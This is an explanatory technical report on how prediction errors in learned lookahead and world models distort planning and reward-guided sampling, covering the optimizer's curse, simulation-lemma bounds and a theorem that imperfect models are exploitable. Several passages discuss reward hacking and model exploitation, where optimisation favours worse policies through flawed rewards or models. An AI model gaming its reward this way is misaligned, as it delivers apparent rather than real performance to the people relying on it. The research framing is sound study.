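# How errors in learned lookahead models corrupt reward-guided decisions

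## What a lookahead model predicts and how a decision uses it

A lookahead model is trained to predict what will follow from the present state. A decision method runs the model on each available option, scores the predicted outcomes with a reward, and chooses the option with the highest score. Robots plan movements this way, and some image generators do the same to favour pictures that people like. Any error in the predictions carries over into the scores. Because the method picks the highest score, it tends to choose options whose scores are too high, so an error that looks small on average can do more harm once a choice depends on it.

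### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define the state of a system as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines its future regardless of its past. For a cart with a pole hinged on top, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An action is what the agent does at one step, such as pushing the cart with a certain force. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance in many problems, and returns a reward, a single number that measures how well that step went.

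The agent often sees only part of the state, for instance through a camera. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts from this harder case, where the policy has to work from the whole history of observations and actions.

A good reward now can lead to a bad position later, so decision methods work with value, the reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards:

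$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s\,\right]$$

The superscript marks the policy that the agent follows from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With this discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. It is roughly how far ahead a prediction still affects the decision.

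If the agent already knows the value of every state it might reach next, planning shrinks to a single step. It scores action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right]$$

and takes the action with the highest score. Here $R$ is the reward function and $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The agent rarely knows the true $p$, and a learned lookahead model stands in for it.

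Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives +2 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2. B does better than A seven times out of ten, but its rarer outcome is bad enough to make A the right choice. An exact lookahead model lists both outcomes of B with their true probabilities, so an agent that scores actions by expected reward picks A.

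### Predict, score, choose, act

To see further than one step, the method feeds the model's prediction back in as the next input, along with the next action, and repeats. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout. For a model $f$ that gives a single prediction, three steps look like this:

$$\hat s_{t+3}=f(f(f(s_t,a_t),a_{t+1}),a_{t+2})$$

A probabilistic model draws each next state at random, so repeated rollouts of the same plan can produce different futures. Their average reward estimates the plan's value. The agent scores its candidate plans this way, acts on the best one, observes what happens, and predicts again from there.

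In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first fits the lookahead model to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It can then plan while it acts, usually through model predictive control. At every step, the controller works out the best sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out only the first, then measures the new state and plans again. Gammelli and colleagues date the method to the process industries of the 1970s, especially chemical engineering, where reactions were slow enough to leave time for the computation. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because each new measurement replaces a predicted state with a real one, but it cannot undo an action already taken because of that prediction.

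The other use of the model is to train a policy on imagined data. Dyna-Q, an early algorithm that Gammelli and colleagues describe, keeps a table or network of estimated values for each action in each state. After every real step, it updates both these estimates and the model. Then it picks states from its records, uses the model to generate a next state and a reward for each, and updates the estimates again as though those transitions had been real. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that search at decision time from methods that amortise the search, meaning that they do the search once, during training, to produce a policy that acts directly. An amortised policy does no planning when it acts, so nothing at that point shows which of its behaviours came from imagined experience. The imagined steps also need rewards, which Zhu notes come from a learned reward predictor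 or from a separate evaluator such as a vision-language model.

Diffusion models reach the same loop from another direction. A diffusion model generates an image, a molecule or a plan by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. For training, one takes a clean sample $z$ and mixes in noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the convention that $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is clean data, so $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1 while $\sigma_t$ falls from 1 to 0. Many other papers use the reverse convention. A network trained to remove the noise learns the denoiser, which returns the average of all the clean samples that could have produced $x_t$. Early in the process, very different images could have produced the same $x_t$, and their average may not resemble any of them.

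Suppose now that someone has a reward $r(z)$, say a measure of how well a picture fits its caption. Simply maximising it could lead far away from anything that looks like a picture. The usual aim is therefore to sample from the reward-tilted distribution

$$p^{r}(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(z)\,e^{r(z)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the original generator and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Between two pictures that the generator would produce equally often, one extra point of reward makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely. To sample from this distribution the generator has to know, at each step, how promising a half-denoised sample is. The exact answer is the soft value

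$$V_t(x_t)=\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,e^{r(z)}\mid x_t\,\right]$$

with the average taken over all the finished samples that $x_t$ could still become. Those possible endings, with their probabilities, are what the lookahead model has to supply. Steering then adds a multiple of the gradient of $V_t$ to each sampling step, which pushes the sample towards more promising regions. Computing the average exactly would mean finishing the sample many times over at every step, and practical methods use cheaper estimates.

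The soft value can rank options differently from the expected reward, as the A-or-B choice shows. Let A and B be two half-denoised samples, with the payoffs as the rewards of their possible endings. The soft value of A is 1, and that of B is $\log(0.7e^{2}+0.3e^{-4})$, or about 1.64, so B ranks first even though every probability is correct. This ranking makes sense for a sampler, which can keep steering B towards its good ending. A robot facing the same odds cannot influence which outcome occurs, so A is still the right choice for it.

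Robots can also plan with diffusion models. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) trained a diffusion model on whole trajectories of states and actions, and a second network to predict a trajectory's total reward. At each step, the planner starts with a noisy plan and denoises it, using the second network's gradients to push it towards higher reward while keeping the plan's first state fixed at the robot's current state. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again. The same diffusion model can serve many tasks because only the second network depends on the reward.

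The remaining form is search in a world model, a lookahead model that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Some world models predict the next video frames. Others compress the history of observations into a latent code, a short list of numbers, and predict the next code from the current one and an action. In a simple example from Zhu, the planner encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted final code is closest to the goal's code, so the score is a distance. MuZero, a system from DeepMind, combines latent prediction with tree search, which branches on possible actions and concentrates computation on the promising branches.

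A latent model does not need to reproduce the world in full. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, requires only that a model predict what matters for decisions, such as rewards, constraints or the relevant parts of future states. But a model can have low prediction error in its latent codes and still fail to predict these things. In Zhu's extreme case, the encoder turns every history into the same constant, so the next code is perfectly predictable but gives the planner no information. Many video models learn from footage that does not record actions, so they average over whatever the people or machines in the footage did. They can show what usually comes next, but that is of limited help in comparing actions.

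### Where a wrong score comes from

The formula for $Q(s,a)$ above combines the lookahead model's predictions, the reward function, and the value of the next state, and each can be wrong while the other two are right. In the A-or-B choice, the 0.7 and the 0.3 come from the lookahead model, and the payoffs come from the reward function. If the game went on afterwards, the agent would also need the value of the position each outcome led to. A critic, which is a learned approximation of the value function, usually supplies that value, since a rollout has to stop somewhere. The critic is at fault if a chess program correctly predicts the position five moves ahead but is wrong about who is winning, while the lookahead model is at fault if the program predicts a reply that the opponent would never play.

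*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the first two errors separate names. Model exploitation occurs when the transition model is wrong and optimisation comes to prefer the worse of two policies, and reward hacking is the same outcome with a wrong reward function. From here on, this report focuses on errors in the lookahead model, but the other two still matter because experiments mix all three. When an agent earns less than it predicted, any of the three may be responsible, and the return alone is not enough to tell which. Latent models make the errors even harder to separate, since many learn to predict rewards or values jointly with the next code, so one network contributes to several terms of the score.

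### How the terms arose

Researchers had run into this problem by the 1990s, before it had its current names. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, Schneider simulated a cart that had to move to a target quickly without dropping its pole. One planner treated a model built from 50 data points as correct. It succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the best path according to the model strayed far from the data. A more cautious planner averaged over the uncertainty in the model's predictions and succeeded from 17 units away with the same 50 points. Its score, where lower is better, fell from 12,393 on the first trial to 6,270 on the third, after the model had been updated with the new data. The simulation covers only one task, but both planners started with the same data and differed only in how they treated uncertainty. Atkeson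 (1997), in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reported a related difficulty early in learning, when planners that stuck strictly to the learned model often failed to find reasonable plans and planners that followed it more loosely often did better.

"Model bias" has had several meanings. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used it for the assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough, citing three 1997 papers, including Schneider's. Far from the data, they wrote, a model that commits to one function makes "essentially arbitrary" predictions "with full confidence". Their remedy was a model that assigns probabilities to many plausible functions, and with it a real cart learned to swing up and balance a pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) uses the term for picking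 one model out of many plausible ones and trusting it completely. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses it for a consequence of the assumption described in *PILCO*, the policy's exploitation of regions where the model departs from reality.

"Compounding error" has been used more consistently. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) credits it to work by Talvitie in 2014 and by Venkatraman and colleagues in 2015, among others. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines it as the combination of an imperfect model and, after the first step, inaccurate inputs, which are the model's own earlier outputs. Some of these inputs describe impossible states, which training has not prepared the model to handle. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*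 (2022) measures the effect as the mean squared error at each step of a rollout.

The third term, "model exploitation", is the newest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces it to Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and to a 2019 paper by Janner and others. Janner and colleagues later compared the plans that strong optimisers find in learned models to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a network. Exploitation doesn't require intent, because a search returns the highest-scoring plan it can find, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. It differs from compounding error, which can occur in a rollout of one fixed plan, because it requires a choice between plans and can happen after a single predicted step.

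Researchers have used very different methods to study how prediction errors harm decisions. Proofs and derivations cover every case that meets their assumptions, but they do not establish how often trained networks meet them. Small test problems have known right answers, which makes wrong choices easy to identify, though these problems are simpler than any a robot faces. Some groups retrain control agents with a better or more cautious predictor and compare the rewards. A gain is useful in practice, but the predictor may not be the only thing that changed. Studies of guided generators usually measure reward and sample quality, and a sample can earn a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward measure. Audits of planners come closer to the mechanism because they compare the plans a search selected with those it passed over. Where a robot or simulator can carry out the imagined plan, researchers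 can directly measure the gap between predicted and actual success, though not necessarily its cause. Other studies test detectors meant to flag unreliable predictions before anyone acts on them. A detector can do well on ordinary data and still miss the errors that a planner selects.

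## Proofs that prediction error can reverse the choice of plan

Suppose a planner compares N equally good plans. Each plan's score equals its true value plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so every score is right on average. If the planner picks the plan with the highest score, that score exceeds the true value by an average of 1.54σ with ten plans and 2.51σ with a hundred. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their table, which gives 0.56σ for two plans and 1.03σ for four. The overestimate grows more slowly as N increases, but each extra plan still adds a little, even in a search over thousands.

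### Why unbiased scores give a biased winner

The proof takes three lines and needs neither Gaussian nor independent errors. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its score. Write $i^*$ for the plan with the highest score and $b$ for the plan that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i^*}-v_b\;\ge\;\hat v_b-v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than $b$, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher score than $i^*$. The scores are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The winner's overestimate, on the left, therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero if errors sometimes give a worse plan the highest score.

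The planner overestimates its chosen plan most when all the plans have equal true value. If three plans are spaced one σ apart in true value, the average overestimate is 0.54σ and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. If they are spaced three σ apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07σ and the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these figures. An error in the original simulation had put the first overestimate at only 0.22σ.

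Errors shared across plans do less harm than independent ones. Ben-Haim's notes include a case with two equally good plans, each scored too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time. If both scores always have the same error, the winner's score is too high only half the time and is right on average. Plans scored by one lookahead model share many of its errors, so estimating the winner's bias from the number of candidates alone overstates it when the candidates are similar. Sharing reduces the bias less when the search covers a wide range of plans.

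### Shrinking the scores

When all plans are equally good, an inflated score costs nothing except a broken promise. The choice itself suffers when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose that unfamiliar plans have true values spread around μ with standard deviation τ, and that their scores carry errors of standard deviation σ. If both spreads are Gaussian, the best estimate of a plan's true value given its score is

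$$\mathbb{E}[v_i\mid\hat v_i]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v_i-\mu)$$

which pulls the score back towards μ, and pulls harder the noisier it is.

A planner compares ten unfamiliar plans, with μ = 0, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, to one familiar plan known to be worth exactly 1. The highest of the ten scores averages 1.72 and exceeds 1 about 87% of the time, so if the planner chooses by raw score, it usually rejects the familiar plan. But the shrinkage factor is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the top-scoring unfamiliar plan is worth only about 0.34 on average. After shrinking, an unfamiliar plan needs a raw score above 5 to beat the familiar one.

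The correction works because a shrunken score is the plan's expected true value given the evidence, and this holds whichever plan ranks first. It requires reliable values of μ and τ, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get them. If every plan has the same μ, τ and σ, the correction fixes the forecast but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar split in practice. They studied Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates exceeded their advantage on fresh items by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Shrinking the scores reduced this gap to 0.6 points. But over whole runs, using shrunken scores to decide which rewrites to keep did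 not beat simply keeping any that scored better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, concludes, in a related theoretical result, that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to value the winner accurately or to minimise the loss from choosing wrongly.

The arguments above treat errors as noise that would average out if the plan could be scored again, but a learned predictor repeats the same error every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives two examples in which the overestimate can be arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on held-out data, the historical decisions were random, and a second model trained on separate data does the evaluation. In the first example, the model family is too simple to contain the truth. In the second, the family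 contains the truth, but regularisation, a penalty that keeps models from overfitting, pulls predictions towards zero where data are sparse. The bias is tiny on the recorded data and grows when the optimiser moves decisions into regions with little data. Training the second model on separate data removes the noise the two models would otherwise share, but both still have this bias.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting designed so that no policy could beat random assignment. Standard model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Calibration averaged over past data evidently does not prevent errors in evaluating a decision that departs from those data. The next section covers what stronger forms of calibration can guarantee.

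### From one-step error to value error

In a rollout, the errors enter through the transition probabilities, and the question becomes how far a small mistake at each step can move the value. The usual measure of the mistake is the total variation distance

$$\delta=\max_{s,a}\;\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\left|\,p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\right|$$

the share of probability that the model $\hat p$ puts on the wrong next states, in the state and action where it does worst. In the A-or-B choice, a model that gave B's good outcome a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.70 would have δ = 0.01.

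Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, needed a bound on the resulting value error for their work on exploration. It became known as the simulation lemma. For a fixed policy, known rewards between 0 and 1, and δ as above, its usual form is

$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square in the denominator is the important part. Lecture notes by Jamieson give the lemma as an exact identity, which for state values is

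$$V^\pi-\hat V^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P^\pi-\hat P^\pi)\,V^\pi$$

Here $P^\pi$ and $\hat P^\pi$ are tables of the real and predicted probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. On the right-hand side, the product $(P^\pi-\hat P^\pi)V^\pi$ is the error in value from a single predicted step. At most a share δ of the probability is in the wrong place, and the worst mistake swaps a state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any state can be worth, for a state worth nothing. One step therefore adds an error of at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over the model's rollout, with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ that sum to another $1/(1-\gamma)$. Both factors grow with the horizon, because a longer rollout has more steps where the model can be wrong and each mistake can misplace more value.

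Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this sum counts some errors twice. It charges a fresh δ at every step, so with δ = 0.01 it has misplaced all the probability after 100 steps and goes on misplacing more. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the real and predicted futures still agree. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of it, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps, which is 0.37 after 100 steps at this δ. Outside the overlap the two futures can differ by at most 1 in reward per step. Summing gives

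$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(1-(1-\delta)^t\right)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For δ = 0.01 the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Usual simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

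At γ = 0.999, the usual lemma's bound on the error is ten times the largest possible value, so it is uninformative. The tight bound never exceeds that value, but even under it, a one-per-cent error can eliminate half of the value at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible from δ alone. In their example, the true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's is about 50, because the imagined 1% risk has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99.

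When the agent uses the model to choose a policy, it can lose up to twice the error bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one it ranks highest.

The identity also shows which errors do no damage. If the model only moves probability between states of equal value, $(P^\pi-\hat P^\pi)V^\pi$ is zero however large δ is. A robot's model might always confuse two corridors that lead to the same place, so that δ equals 1, and still value every plan correctly. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues developed this idea into the value equivalence principle, which treats two models as equivalent if they produce the same one-step value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* argues that the guarantee holds only for the chosen set. If one corridor later turns out to contain a charging station,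 and a new policy would use it, the planner needs a distinction that the model lacks.

### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

If long horizons magnify model error, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead than its task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved a version of this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, and their explanation connects it with the optimizer's curse. They fixed the rewards and asked how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, the set eventually contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state. For ten states and two actions,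 that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A longer planning horizon therefore increases the number of policies that could be chosen because of errors in the model.

Their bound on the loss has a term for each side of the trade. Let $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ be the discount factor that defines the task and γ the smaller one used for planning, with $n$ recorded samples for each state and action and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With probability at least 1 − η, the loss is at most

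$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)+\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}$$

where $L$ is the natural logarithm of $2\,|\Pi_\gamma|\,|A|\,|S|/\eta$ and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The left term is the price of ignoring distant rewards and vanishes when γ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right term is the price of trusting the model. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

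To test the prediction, they drew 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions and set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99. The agents learned their models from between 5 and 50 short trajectories. They performed best in the real problem with an intermediate planning discount, and the best discount rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) replicated the result and also plotted the bound for the same kind of problem. The bound was far too loose to use for choosing a planning horizon. With fewer than 50,000 samples per state and action, it is lowest when the agent ignores the future altogether, whereas the actual agents benefited from looking ahead after a few dozen trajectories. The theorem explains why an intermediate discount works best, but finding that discount still requires experiments.

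The argument extends beyond discounting. Arumugam and colleagues proved that for any restricted set of policies, the loss is at most the value given up by the restriction plus twice the largest value error within the set. In one of their tests, the planner had to assume it would sometimes act at random, which makes it hard to fit a plan to the model's errors. Moderate randomness worked best, and less was needed as the data grew.

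### When two models disagree about which policy is better

Bounds on value error limit how bad a choice can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks instead about order: does the model ever prefer the worse of two policies? Write $J_p(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward of policy π in the real environment and $J_{\hat p}(\pi)$ for the same quantity in the model. The pair is exploitable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

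$$J_p(\pi)>J_p(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat p}(\pi')>J_{\hat p}(\pi)$$

The paper's main theorem is that such a reversal always exists if the models are non-trivial and non-equivalent and the policy set contains an open subset.

A model is trivial if all policies have the same value in it, for example when the actions make no difference to what follows. Two models are equivalent if they rank every pair of policies identically, ties included. An open subset contains some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities, in any state and in any combination. The set of all randomised policies meets this condition, but a shortlist of ten plans does not, and a family of policies with a single adjustable setting does so only if the problem is tiny.

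Non-equivalence is a slightly weaker condition than reversal, since two models can fail to be equivalent merely because one ranks two policies as equal and the other ranks one higher. The theorem shows that, in a rich policy set, two models that disagree over a tie must also strictly reverse some other pair. A simplified model that only turns some differences into ties and gets the rest right is therefore impossible there.

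The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the gradient of $J_p$ gives the direction in which real value rises fastest, and a second gradient does the same for predicted value. Unless the two gradients point in the same direction, some small step raises real value and lowers predicted value. That step and its opposite, taken from the same point, lead to a reversed pair, meaning two policies that real value and predicted value rank in opposite orders.

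A reversal can be avoided only if the arrows line up throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. The values of such a function on one small patch determine it everywhere, so arrows that line up on that patch must line up everywhere. The policies that share a given real value form a connected set. Real value is constant along any path inside that set, and because the arrows line up, predicted value is constant too. Predicted value is then a strictly increasing function of real value. This would make the models equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

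The paper shows that reversals also occur among policies people might use. Its theorem applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open subsets. If the margin refers to real value, a reversal between two policies in the near-optimal set can lose at most that margin.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that reward hacking, the counterpart of exploitation for wrong rewards, is unavoidable on open policy sets. Their proof relied on a policy's value being linear in the rewards, and value is not linear in the transition probabilities. The gradient argument covers both cases. A model error that reverses a pair of policies can also be translated directly into a wrong reward. Given a reversed pair, define a new reward that is positive wherever π′ spends more time than π in the real environment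 and negative wherever it spends less. π′ scores higher than π under this reward. However, a wrong reward cannot always be translated into a model error. If one reward function favors pressing the left button in every state and another favors pressing the right, their best policies differ, but no error about where the buttons lead could cause that difference.

Reward errors and transition-model errors also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that any finite set has an imperfect substitute reward that never reverses a preference, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* had to add to their statement. No such guarantee holds for transition models. The counterexample has two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. One policy chooses the rewarded action in both states, another in only one state,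 and the third in neither. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order. No preference is reversed, but there is also no non-equivalent model to serve as a safe substitute, so the guarantee fails. This result is weaker than "finite sets are exploitable", and some finite sets are safe. If every value error is at most $B$ and every two plans differ in real value by more than $2B$, the model must rank them all correctly.

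### How large a reversal can be

To put a size on reversals, the paper allows a tolerance ε. A pair of models counts as ε-exploitable only if each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Suppose each policy's value in one model differs from its value in the other by at most $B$, the tight bound of Lobel and Parr. A reversal of more than ε on both sides needs a combined error above 2ε, and two policies can supply at most $2B$, so no such reversal can happen while $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the safe horizon, for rewards between 0 and 1:

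$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. A model ten times as accurate extends the horizon only to about 33 steps, since the horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy. Planning at γ = 0.99 with the same tolerance requires a model that misplaces no more than about 0.01% of the probability at any step. If the model misplaces 1%, the bound allows reversals of up to about 50, on a scale where the best policy can earn 100.

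A two-state problem reaches this limit. The starting state pays 1 per step. The safe action always keeps the agent there, while the risky action has a 1% chance of moving it to a state that pays nothing forever. Always taking the safe action earns 100, and always taking the risky one earns about 50. The model swaps the two actions' effects, so it predicts these values in reverse. A planner that maximises predicted reward therefore always chooses the risky action and earns about half of what it could have, even though the model is 99% right about each step.

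Most errors cause smaller reversals than the bound allows. The paper gives four examples with three states and γ = 0.9, restricted to policies that take the same action with the same probability in every state. Two of the models produce no reversal, although their errors are 0.14 and 0.40 and the bound allows reversals of 5.6 and 7.8. The other two came from a computer search for exploitable pairs. A model with δ = 0.81 reversed preferences by at most 0.66, while a more accurate one with δ = 0.64 reversed them by as much as 4.35. Total variation is evidently a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous, because it doesn't measure where the misplaced probability goes.

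Even if a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the error may not affect the planner's choice. In the two-action problem, the model ranks the bad policy highest, so any competent search selects it. In other problems, the reversed pair may be two mediocre policies that an optimiser would reject in favour of a good one. The theorem does not show which case is typical, and only experiments that compare predicted with achieved returns can measure this.

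The results also assume finitely many states and actions, with the state fully visible to the agent. Most robots don't meet these assumptions, and when a continuous space is approximated with small cells, δ can be large even if the physical error is small. Suppose a robot's workspace is divided into one-millimetre cells, and the model predicts with certainty a cell next to the right one. The real and predicted distributions then don't overlap, so δ equals 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps, even though a one-millimetre error may not matter for the task. Lobel and Parr point to earlier work on smooth dynamics, where nearby states lead to nearby states and the error in a multi-step prediction can be bounded in terms of distance instead.

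## How wrong probabilities and missing outcomes change a value

In the A-or-B choice, action A always pays 1, while action B pays +2 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. Suppose the lookahead model gives B's good outcome a probability of $\hat p$ instead. Its predicted expected reward for B is then

$$2\hat p-4(1-\hat p)=6\hat p-4$$

so each percentage point of misplaced probability moves B's score by 0.06. The score overtakes A's when $\hat p$ passes 5/6, or about 0.833. A model that puts the good outcome at 0.80 is wrong by ten points and does no harm, because the agent still picks A. At 0.85 the model scores B at 1.1, so the agent picks B and earns 0.2 on average where it could have had 1. If the model drops the bad outcome altogether, B's score rises to 2. The agent makes the same choice as at 0.85 and loses the same 0.8, though its forecast is now too high by 1.8 instead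 of 0.9.

The same errors have different effects when A and B are half-denoised samples scored by soft value.

| Model's probability for B's good outcome | Expected reward of B | Higher by expected reward | Soft value of B | Higher by soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.2 | A | 1.64 | B |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | A | 1.78 | B |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | B | 1.84 | B |
| 1 (bad outcome dropped) | 2 | B | 2.00 | B |
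| 0 (good outcome dropped) | −4 | A | −4.00 | A |

Dropping the bad outcome multiplies B's expected reward by ten but raises its soft value only from 1.64 to 2.00. The soft value averages $e^{r}$, and $e^{-4}$ is about 0.018, so the bad outcome contributed almost nothing. B keeps its lead until the model's probability for the good outcome falls to about 0.37.

A rare good ending has the opposite effect. A sample that ends with a reward of 4 with probability 0.05 and a reward of 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.2 and a soft value of $\log(0.95+0.05e^{4})$, or 1.30. If the model omits the rare ending, both values become 0. The sample should rank above one with a certain reward of 1 by soft value, but the omission puts it below. It ranks below by expected reward with or without the omission.

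Both cases follow from one calculation. Let the dropped outcome have probability $q$ and reward $r$, let every other outcome have reward $m$, and let the model spread the missing probability over the others. The model's score then differs from the correct one by

$$q\,(m-r)\ \text{ for expected reward},\qquad -\log\left(1-q+q\,e^{\,r-m}\right)\ \text{ for soft value}$$

Omitting a bad outcome with probability $q$ raises the soft value by at most $-\log(1-q)$, however bad the outcome is. For example, if a crash has a 1% chance and a reward of −1,000, and every other outcome scores 0, omitting the crash raises the expected reward by 10 but the soft value by only about 0.01. Omitting a good outcome always lowers the soft value more than the expected reward. Missing rare disasters therefore do the most harm to an agent that maximises expected reward, while a reward-guided sampler is harmed most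 by missing rare successes.

Omitting an outcome can make an option's score too high or too low. Overestimates are easier to detect because the agent tends to choose the overrated option and then receives less reward than predicted. An underrated option tends to lose the comparison, so the agent doesn't try it and the error goes undetected.

### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

One outcome cannot show that a prediction of 0.7 was wrong, so statisticians check predictions in groups. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a model $\hat T$ of discrete next states calibrated if

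$$P\left(S'=s'\mid \hat T(S'=s'\mid S,A)=p\right)=p$$

for every next state $s'$ and every probability $p$. Among all the occasions on which the model gave a transition a probability of 0.8, the transition should happen 80% of the time.

A continuous quantity, such as a joint angle, has no single value with positive probability, and the definition uses quantiles instead. The model's 10% quantile is the value that it expects the outcome to fall below 10% of the time. With $F_{S,A}$ as the model's cumulative distribution, calibration means

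$$P\left(S'\le F^{-1}_{S,A}(p)\right)=p\quad\text{for all } p\in[0,1]$$

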